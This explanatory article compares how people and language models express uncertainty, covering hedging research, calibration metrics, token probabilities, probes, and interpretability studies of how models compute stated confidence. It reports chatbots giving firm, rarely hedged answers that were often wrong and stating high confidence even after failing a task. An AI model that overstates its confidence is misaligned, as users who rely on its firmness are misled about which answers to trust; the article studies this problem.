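# How communicating uncertainty differs between people and language models

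## How people express doubt, and how a language model writes

Communicating uncertainty means letting an audience know how far to rely on a claim. People do this with words such as "probably", numbers such as "a 70% chance" and, in conversation, their tone of voice and hesitations. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce the same words and numbers. Psychologists have measured how people interpret such phrases since the 1960s. Research on language models that put their own uncertainty into words is much more recent. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found 53 relevant papers, none from before 2022.

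Suppose an employee wants to know whether her company can leave its office lease before June. She asks a colleague, who replies, "I think so, there's a break clause." She asks a chatbot, and it produces the same sentence.

When a manager asks a colleague about a lease and he says "I think so," she can judge the answer by what she knows about him. She may know that he negotiated the lease, or that he joined last month. She remembers how often he was right when he said "I think so" before, and she notices whether he pauses. He has a reason not to bluff, because he will be in the office tomorrow if the answer proves wrong, but he may also be softening the answer because she is his manager. With a chatbot, she has the text, her own sense of whether the claim is plausible, any document the answer cites, and some experience or hearsay about the product. Her experience may go out of date without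 notice, since a company can put a new model behind the same name. However, she can ask the chatbot the same question ten times to see whether the answer changes, which a colleague would be unlikely to tolerate.

### Words and numbers for doubt

A hedge is a word or phrase that presents a claim as less certain, such as "I think so", "might", "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". A strengthener, such as "definitely" or "I am sure that", presents a claim as more certain. Adding either to "the lease has a break clause" doesn't change whether the lease has one.

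It is hard to determine how much a given hedge weakens a claim. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people have used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That range combines the numbers readers attach to the word with the situations in which speakers choose it, so it overstates how much readers alone disagree. Readers still disagree widely, though, in a survey cited by van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*. Its respondents gave "possible" a median of 38.5%, with the middle half of the answers running from about 17% to 60%.

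The survey comes from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which also tabulates the average readings of 52 expressions across 20 studies. For most expressions, the averages differed little between students, physicians and science writers. Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. They also found that adding "very" or a negation roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "probable" means 70%, "very probable" should mean about 85%.

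The average meaning people give to a probability word is stable, but individual readings vary widely. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies and ranked 35 expressions, from "impossible" at 7% to "definite" at 95%. They also cite a study in which individual readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. Experts are no more consistent. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when the subject was avalanches, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. The word's meaning seems to shift with how common the event usually is. European Commission guidance on drug labels reserves "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, but Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation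 of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found that lay readers put "rare" at about 10% on average, a hundred times the top of the official range.

Individuals use probability words more consistently than people do as a group. Vogel and colleagues cite work in which each person kept a fairly stable personal vocabulary of these words, which is why the employee can learn what her colleague means by "I think so". But *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites studies in which the same person's reading of a phrase shifted with the context, such as how common the event was to begin with.

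Some of the vagueness comes from the way people choose between words, and van Tiel and colleagues worked out how. They showed 255 people pictures of vases that each held 100 red and black marbles, and asked them to complete the sentence "If you randomly take a marble from this vase, ___ that it is red" without using numbers. Each frequent phrase clustered around its own stretch of the scale. One theory builds that cluster into the meaning of the word. Its rival gives "possible" a bare literal meaning, a probability above zero, and leaves the rest to the speaker's choice. In the authors' model of a cooperative speaker, the chance of choosing word *m* for a vase with *t* red marbles is

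P(m | t) ∝ salience(m) × L(t | m)^λ

where salience is how easily the word comes to mind, L(t | m) is the chance that a listener who takes words literally would guess *t* on hearing *m*, and λ measures how reliably the speaker picks the most helpful word.

An example with two words shows how this works. Let "possible" be true above 0% and "likely" true above 50%, let both be equally salient, and set λ to 1. A literal listener has 100 vases to choose from after hearing "possible" and 50 after hearing "likely". A speaker who sees 70 red marbles could truthfully use either word, but "likely" gives the listener twice the chance of guessing right, so she says it two times in three. A speaker who sees 30 red marbles can truthfully say only "possible". If all vases are equally common, someone who hears "possible" from a speaker who chooses words this way can infer three-to-one odds that at most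 half the marbles are red, although the word literally rules out only zero.

On data from 60 participants held back for testing, the bare-meaning theory with a cooperative speaker predicted the choices about as well as the cluster theory did (a gap of 6.4 points of log predictive score, with a standard error of 8.0). When the bare-meaning theory instead assumed a speaker who cared only about telling the truth, it fell 63.2 points behind. So a good part of what "possible" conveys may come from the listener's assumption that the speaker would have used a stronger word if one had been true. That assumption is about how the speaker chooses words, and it needs separate support when the speaker is a language model.

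Numbers avoid some of this trouble, but they are less exact than they look. Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners treat multiples of five as round and take "65%" as an approximation, while "52%" implies that somebody calculated it. Speakers normally round 52 to 50, but they would mislead listeners by reporting 50 as 52. A number can also describe either the world ("There is a 60% chance") or the speaker's own certainty ("I am 60% certain"). When researchers ask a person or a model for a number of the second kind, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, the answer is a stated confidence.

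People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, call this the preference paradox, and add that physicians use numbers more when a drug's side effect is severe. Andreadis and colleagues found that most patients preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of 12 samples. Several institutions have tried to standardize the words by assigning them numerical ranges, but the ranges differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Readers mostly still interpret the words in their own way, though Dhami and Mandel report that printing the range in brackets after each word raised agreement with the climate panel's scale from 28% to 54%.

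### Hedging for reasons other than doubt

A hedge can be an imprecise report of a probability, as described so far, but it often serves another purpose as well or instead. Politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1978, begins with "face", the standing that each party to a conversation wants to keep. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) describe two claims the theory makes about uncertainty: speakers who announce bad news may want to protect somebody's face as well as inform, and they may do so by changing the probability they state.

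Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which a sender must tell a friend that the friend's stocks have a 50% chance of losing value. Senders who want only to inform tend to choose "evenly probable", while those who want to spare the friend's feelings are more likely to say "a small probability". The softened wording influences whether the friend intends to sell.

In the research that Ulmer and colleagues collect, people hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status, such as a manager, teacher or parent, and when the consequences are serious, as with a poor financial decision. Hedging also protects speakers, who lose credibility when a strong claim proves false. A junior analyst who tells a director that the figures "might be slightly off" could be unsure whether there is an error, or could be sure of it and speaking carefully.

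The evidence for this account is uneven. Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, noted that earlier support came from how hearers interpret hedges, which leaves open whether speakers hedge for that reason. An experiment on what people write gives only partial support. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, participants played a health specialist and wrote a letter giving a certain or an uncertain diagnosis, either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and used more words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", but not more explicit hedges. Role-play on paper may miss what people do face to face, but the result is a reason not to read every "possibly" in bad news as tact.

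Listeners try to allow for all this, but they do not always adjust in the right direction. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert in which people judged a "possible" case of deafness more probable than a "possible" case of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A natural explanation is that they thought the doctor was saying "possible" to soften the news of deafness, and raised their estimate to compensate. Dhami and Mandel report the reverse from exchanges between two people, where face-saving language left receivers thinking that severe events were *less* probable than mild ones. Both results make sense if some listeners correct for the softening and others take it literally. To work out how doubtful a speaker actually is, a listener first has to guess the speaker's motives.

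### Deciding what to believe

In 2010, Dan Sperber and co-authors described this guessing as part of epistemic vigilance, the checks that listeners make on a source's reliability and a message's plausibility before they believe it. In Ulmer and colleagues' account, listeners need these checks because their interests rarely coincide with the speaker's. The listener wants what is true and relevant, while the speaker wants an effect and may overstate or understate confidence to get it. But conversation would be useless if listeners suspected every sentence, so they trust speakers provisionally and keep understanding a sentence separate from believing it.

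Ulmer and colleagues argue that these checks work less well on a chatbot, because the user cannot see the process behind the answer or any intention she could judge, and she often asks because she does not know enough to tell a plausible answer from a wrong one. A patient listening to a doctor may know just as little, but she can see more of the doctor's reasoning and intentions, and the doctor has a licence, colleagues and a reputation to lose.

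A March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* illustrates the problem. Chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined a question. The test covered one narrow task and used models that have since been replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But they show how a source can defeat a reader's vigilance without intending to deceive. If nearly every answer sounds equally firm, a reader cannot use firmness to identify the third that are right.

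### Two ways for confidence to be good

Researchers distinguish two properties of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a speaker is well calibrated, 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence are correct. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates a speaker's right answers from the wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) uses both measures for people and language models.

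A speaker can have calibration without sensitivity, or the reverse. A consultant who answers 100 questions, says "70%" every time, and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because a client can't tell from his reports which 30 answers to check. A second consultant also gets 70 right, but says "99%" for every right answer and "90%" for every wrong one. Her reports average about 96%, so she is badly overconfident, but a client who has noticed her habit can tell exactly which answers are wrong.

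A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first consultant scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second scores 1. Steyvers and Peters show an intermediate case, in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was also overconfident.

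For calibration the usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts all answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin *m*, acc(Bₘ) is the share of that bin's answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A perfect score is zero.

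Suppose a source gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. It gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence, and 60 of those are right.

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Low | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.10, so the source's confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points on average. All of the error comes from the answers that sound most certain, which can't be seen from the ECE alone. The AUC for the same 200 answers is about 0.55, so the source's confidence is barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

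The ECE can miss errors that cancel out within a bin. For example, a bin might contain 50 answers held at 81% confidence, all of them right, and 50 held at 99%, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the gap is zero, although the first group is underconfident by 19 points and the second is overconfident by 19. Narrower bins would catch this, but each would contain fewer answers, making the estimates noisier.

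Both measures require numbers. Researchers must either translate hedges and strengtheners into probabilities, even though people disagree about what "possible" and "likely" mean, or count how often these words accompany right and wrong answers. Ulmer and colleagues do the latter, using a statistic called Yule's Y. It is 1 when a source uses strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and −1 when the source does the opposite.

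Poor calibration in a person does not necessarily reflect poor self-knowledge, either. Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best strategy, depending on the consequences of errors. Someone who would suffer serious consequences from a confident mistake has good reason to report less confidence than she feels.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

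Suppose the text so far reads "The lease ends in", and the model gives "June" a probability of 60%, "July" 30% and "May" 10%. Over many runs, about six answers in ten will name June and one in ten will name May. Operators can sharpen or flatten these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three values become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 before rescaling, so "June" rises to about 78%. When T is close to zero, the software picks "June" almost every time.

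A reader sees only one of the answers the model could have given. "The lease ends in May" looks as firm as "The lease ends in June", though the model gave one six times the probability of the other. Researchers with access to the model can read the token probabilities. They can also ask the same question many times and record how often the answer recurs, which is called its answer agreement. This is a systematic version of the employee's trick of asking again.

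A language model produces hedges the same way it produces other words. A sentence begins with "I think" because those tokens had some probability after the question and the software drew them. The sampling step uses no separate measure of doubt, and nothing in it makes a hedge more likely when a correct answer becomes less likely. Any such link has to come from the model's training.

In the first stage of that training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.5 if that probability was 60%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text, which is not the same as how often it is true.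 The people who wrote that text hedged for different reasons, such as being unsure, having a boss to answer to or having to break bad news. A pretrained model learns where they tended to write "perhaps", whatever their reason was.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples of requests with suitable replies. The model learns to answer a question, where before it might have continued with more questions. The examples also contain their own patterns of hedging, which the model picks up.

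In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. When the scores come from human ratings, people compare alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and then scores answers on a large scale. When the rewards are checkable, a program scores the answers by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. In both cases, the score usually applies to the whole answer, so any hedges or strengtheners in it become more or less probable along with the rest.

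## What a model's stated confidence is based on

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the chatbot produces a number the same way it produces any other text, by sampling tokens. A reply of "90" might depend on how well the answer fits the question, or it might just be what tends to follow such a request. Researchers try to find out which by comparing the number with other measures of the model's confidence, and by altering the model's internal computations to see whether the number changes.

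### Four measures of confidence

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. A researcher can look for confidence in the activations, in the probabilities, in the model's answers over many runs, or in what the model says about its confidence.

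A hare's nest is called a "form". Suppose that a model, when asked for this name, replies "Form" 30% of the time, "A form" 30%, "It's called a form" 20% and "A burrow" 20%. This time it replies "Form".

| Measure | How a researcher obtains it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads off the probability the model gave to the exact words of its answer | 30% |
| Answer agreement | Asks many times and counts the replies that mean the same thing | 80% |
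| Probe | Trains a small classifier to predict, from the activations, whether an answer is right | 65% |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number | 95% |

The figures are hypothetical, but gaps like these have ordinary causes. Token probability is low here because three correct wordings share the probability between them. It also falls as answers get longer, since the probability of a whole answer is a product:

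P(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which here corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token.

Answer agreement ignores differences in wording, but it measures whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. A model that replied "burrow" every time would have perfect agreement. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. All ten answers were right for 48.2% of the questions and wrong for 36.5%. When all ten wrong answers to a question are the same, measuring agreement doesn't reveal the error.

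A probe is usually a logistic regression. It computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from questions with known answers, and σ converts the result into a probability. If a probe works, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information when it writes. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which most companies do not give. Stated confidence is the only one of these measures that an ordinary user can get by asking a single question.

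### When the model computes its confidence

A model might assess its answer only when someone asks for a confidence rating, or it might assess the answer while writing it, store the result and retrieve it on request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They all work for Google DeepMind, which develops the model.

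Their prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The experiments focus on two places in this prompt: the line break after the answer, and the colon at the end, where the model produces its rating. In this type of model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at the line break therefore cannot reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If they already contain the model's confidence, the model did not compute it in response to the request.

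The researchers first used activation steering. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones, and added it at a single token. Adding it at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect peaked in layers 21–25 of the model's 62 when they steered at the line break, and in layers 30–35 when they steered at the final colon, as one would expect if the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering had no effect one token after the line break or just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

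Next, the researchers used activation patching. They took answers the model had rated highly and replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. The model could no longer assess its answer, and its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring them at the line break brought back part of the original confidence, but restoring them at the next token brought back almost none.

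These results could also mean that the line break carries the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To check, the researchers took the line break's activations from a question with a low rating and inserted them into a different question with a high one. The rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not consistently raise or lower the rating, so the activations carried information specific to confidence.

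Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism through which one token's activations draw on another's. In the original prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break made no difference, possibly because the information could still reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. They therefore used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to both the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition, while blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect in earlier layers. This suggests that the information passes from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

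That path explains the ratings only in part. Even in the short prompt, blocking it left roughly four in five ratings unchanged, and Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism, not the only one. The prompt also begins by presenting an answer that the model gave earlier, which could hint that a review is coming. Activity at the line break may therefore reflect how a model rereads its answer, which may differ from how it first writes one. The experiments also tested ratings given on request, not the hedges that a model includes in ordinary prose. The main results did hold for mathematics and exam questions, for Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba, and largely for Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

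The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. In research on human decisions, this would be a second-order account of confidence, in which a person assesses a choice using information partly separate from the signal that produced it. In a first-order account, confidence is just the strength of that signal. The distinction matters in practice because only a system with separate information can notice that an answer is wrong after committing to it.

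The average token probability, though, distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the model's ratings did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.71, so separate information is not necessarily better.

Some self-reports do not draw on a state that existed before the question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, and applied them to eight models over 800 conversations. At each turn they also asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. Where ratings and probe readings were significantly related, readings taken after the question explained an average of 13.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with only 2.0% for readings taken before it. Asking for the rating shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. These were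 mood ratings, whereas a confidence rating assesses a specific answer. Still, measuring a model's internal confidence only after asking about it risks measuring an effect of the question.

### Why the stated number runs high

Models state high confidence in many of their wrong answers, which is puzzling if they evaluate their answers. Training is one cause of this overconfidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the trained model that raise its stated confidence.

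They gave factual questions to two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was wrong, they asked for the rating again with the correct answer in place of the model's own. In some cases the model then leaned towards a much *lower* rating, so it was less confident in the truth than in its own mistake. The researchers used these cases to trace which internal connections produced the difference. They measured the model's leaning as

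L = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a token probability. For numbers with two digits, they used the logit of the first token.

Removing 3,000 connections from each network, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the bias towards high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and many of them were the same across different sets of questions.

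The researchers then adjusted the ten most important components while the models rated their answers. On one set of questions, Qwen's expected calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 0.647 to 0.068. However, a model can reduce this error by lowering all its ratings. After the adjustment, Llama's Brier score was 0.161. This score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right one time in five would score 0.16 by reporting 20% confidence in every answer. The results are therefore good evidence that these components inflate the models' ratings, but weak evidence that the adjustment made the models better at recognizing their mistakes.

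A very small model's stated confidence can be almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli, an independent researcher, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions and had it give a percentage confidence with each answer. It got 57.2% right but reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUC of 0.701, and probes of its activations had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the stated percentage. Gemma 3 27B did better in Kumaran and colleagues' tests, but their prompt also described ten classes of confidence, so size may not be the only reason.

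After further training, the stated number reflected some of this information. Cacioli trained the model on confidence targets based on how many of its ten earlier answers had been right. On new questions, the AUC rose to 0.774, but the model reported almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli tried this version after the preregistered one failed, so the result needs replication. The targets also depended on an answer key, so the model may have learned which kinds of question it gets wrong without learning to use information about its own state.

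### Could another model judge the answer as well?

A probe can succeed even if the model has no privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own state that an outside observer of its behaviour could not equally obtain. The probe may have learned only that questions about minor rivers are hard, which any competent observer could know. One way to test for privileged access is to give another model the same text and see whether it does just as well.

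*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Song and colleagues of whether a model's self-report adds anything to the visible text. A model wrote a sentence and then reported whether its temperature, the setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, was high or low. Across the range of actual settings, it generally reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence. Another model that saw the same text judged the temperature as accurately, so the self-report added nothing in this case.

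For correctness, the evidence is more mixed. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues in which a predictor trained on many models' past answers did about as well as probes of one particular model. Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted when model B would be right would therefore also predict model A's correctness about 80% of the time, without any information about A.

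Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict whether each model's answers were correct from its own activations or from another model's. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no consistent advantage. On factual questions where the models differed, they gave an advantage of roughly 5%, and every model showed an advantage on all three factual datasets. On mathematics questions where the models differed, they gave no advantage. A plausible reason is that models have memorized different facts, while any model can judge the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

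The factual advantage may be smaller than measured. On questions where one model succeeds and the other fails, any information in B's activations about B's success is misleading about A, which handicaps the outside probe. But that handicap exists only if activations carry such private information, so it casts more doubt on the size of the advantage than on its existence. The probes also used activations from the question alone, before the model had answered, so they could detect that a model was likely to know something but did not assess a finished answer. A probe's success does not mean that the model's stated confidence uses the same information.

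Kumaran and colleagues' results are compatible with either view of privileged access. They show that the stated confidence depends on an internal state, but this state draws on a question and answer that another model could also read.

Another approach is to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information could. This is evidence of privileged access, but the models had received special training for the task. A model could also succeed by working out what it would do in the imagined situation, without inspecting a record of its own states. Ashuach and colleagues add that the advantage was often limited to simple settings.

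In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models could report internal states that he had created in them. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for a control prompt. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and added the difference to its activations during the conversation. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. In the capital-letters example, the model reported an injected thought before writing anything that would have revealed the concept.

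This design can show that a report depends on an internal state that no reader of the conversation could see, but not how the model produces the report. Lindsey stresses that most attempts failed and that injection is an unnatural situation. He also holds that genuine introspection requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state, and acknowledges that his experiments do not demonstrate this directly.

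Singh and colleagues point out that a program could detect injections reliably by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold, but few people would call this introspection. In Lindsey's experiment, injected states were also unusual, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything odd. To distinguish detecting an injection from reacting to oddness, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept.

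Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected injections in the original design, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not tell the two situations apart. Success at Lindsey's detection task is therefore not enough to establish introspection, though Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models are incapable of it. They could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used. A reaction to oddness would not by itself explain how Claude named the concept, although the injection could have made the relevant word more likely.

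They also found a simpler problem in work by Ji-An and colleagues, who had asked models to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to the activations. Aoki and colleagues removed this kind of shortcut from a related test of whether models can control their activations. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score computed from their activations, without being told what the score measured. They showed no reliable control across the three datasets.

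### How people judge their own answers

People do not have complete access to their own minds either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

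Confidence can also rest on indirect clues. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes the psychologist Asher Koriat's account of how people judge their own performance. In his account, people consider the task itself, since some words are harder to memorize than others, and the circumstances, since words at the end of a list are easier to recall. They also notice how the task felt, for example how easily an answer came to mind. An observer could use the first two kinds of clue, but only the person answering can feel how easily the answer came.

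In a 2012 paper, Koriat proposed that confidence depends on self-consistency. Someone choosing between two answers thinks of several considerations, and is more confident when more of them favor the same answer. People with similar backgrounds tend to think of similar considerations, so they can all be confident in the same wrong answer.

Suppose 70% of the considerations that occur to people favour Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia, and each person thinks of three and follows the majority. About 78% of people will choose Sydney, and all three considerations will agree for 44% of them. The other 22% will choose Canberra, the correct answer, and all three will agree for just 12.5% of them. If people are more confident when their considerations agree, those who choose the popular wrong answer will tend to be more confident than those who choose the right one.

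Answer agreement in a language model works on a similar principle and has the same weakness when errors are consistent. But a person can draw on several considerations while deciding on one answer, whereas measuring answer agreement requires running the model many times, and no run has access to the others. Token probabilities determine how often an answer recurs, but they explained little of Gemma's confidence ratings. A model's reported confidence may therefore be less closely tied to self-consistency than a person's confidence is.

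### Learning from experience

Cash and colleagues compared people's confidence with that of chatbots on the same tasks. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the results of American football games. People's estimates of their own success rate were off by 15.7 percentage points on average, ChatGPT's by 9.4 and Bard's by 11.2. None was good at telling which of their predictions would be right, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.60.

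In March 2024, 106 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners in nine Oscar categories. People's estimates of their own scores were off by 1.66 categories on average, ChatGPT's by 1.30 and Gemini's by 0.80. ChatGPT's confidence distinguished its right predictions from its wrong ones better than people's did, and Gemini's did so about as well as people's. Across these two tasks, the chatbots' confidence was about as accurate as people's and sometimes more accurate, but each chatbot completed the tasks only 9 to 15 times.

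The clearest difference between people and chatbots appeared in a study from May and June 2024, in which 164 people, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. Each chatbot did the task 30 times. After five practice sketches with the correct answers, the people and chatbots estimated how many of the 20 they would get right. They then guessed all 20 without further feedback and estimated their score again.

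| | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

People's average error shrank from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. ChatGPT's grew from 1.47 to 3.67, and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47. Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 and became more confident after trying.

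Cash and colleagues suggest that people improved because they could notice how the task had felt, and that chatbots have no such experience to draw on. But the chatbots' confidence tended to be higher for correct guesses than for wrong ones. The AUC was 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, compared with 0.79 for people, though Gemini's figure is based on only about 28 correct guesses. The chatbots still greatly overestimated how many of their guesses were right, so in the terms of the previous section, their confidence was sensitive but not calibrated.

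All of these chatbots have since been replaced. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for newer models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
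| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The errors are fairly small, but a small error is easier to achieve when accuracy is high. A model that was right 89% of the time and reported 95% confidence in every answer would have an error of 0.06. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average error of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues did not test people or ask the models to estimate their scores afterwards, so their results don't show whether newer models have become better at learning from a task they have just done.

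## Whether the same words carry the same degree of confidence

Most people never ask a chatbot for a percentage and instead judge how far to trust a claim by words like "I think" or "definitely". This works fairly well with a colleague, since each person uses such words fairly consistently. Over a few months, the employee with the lease question can notice that one colleague's "I think so" is right nine times in ten, while another's is right closer to half the time.

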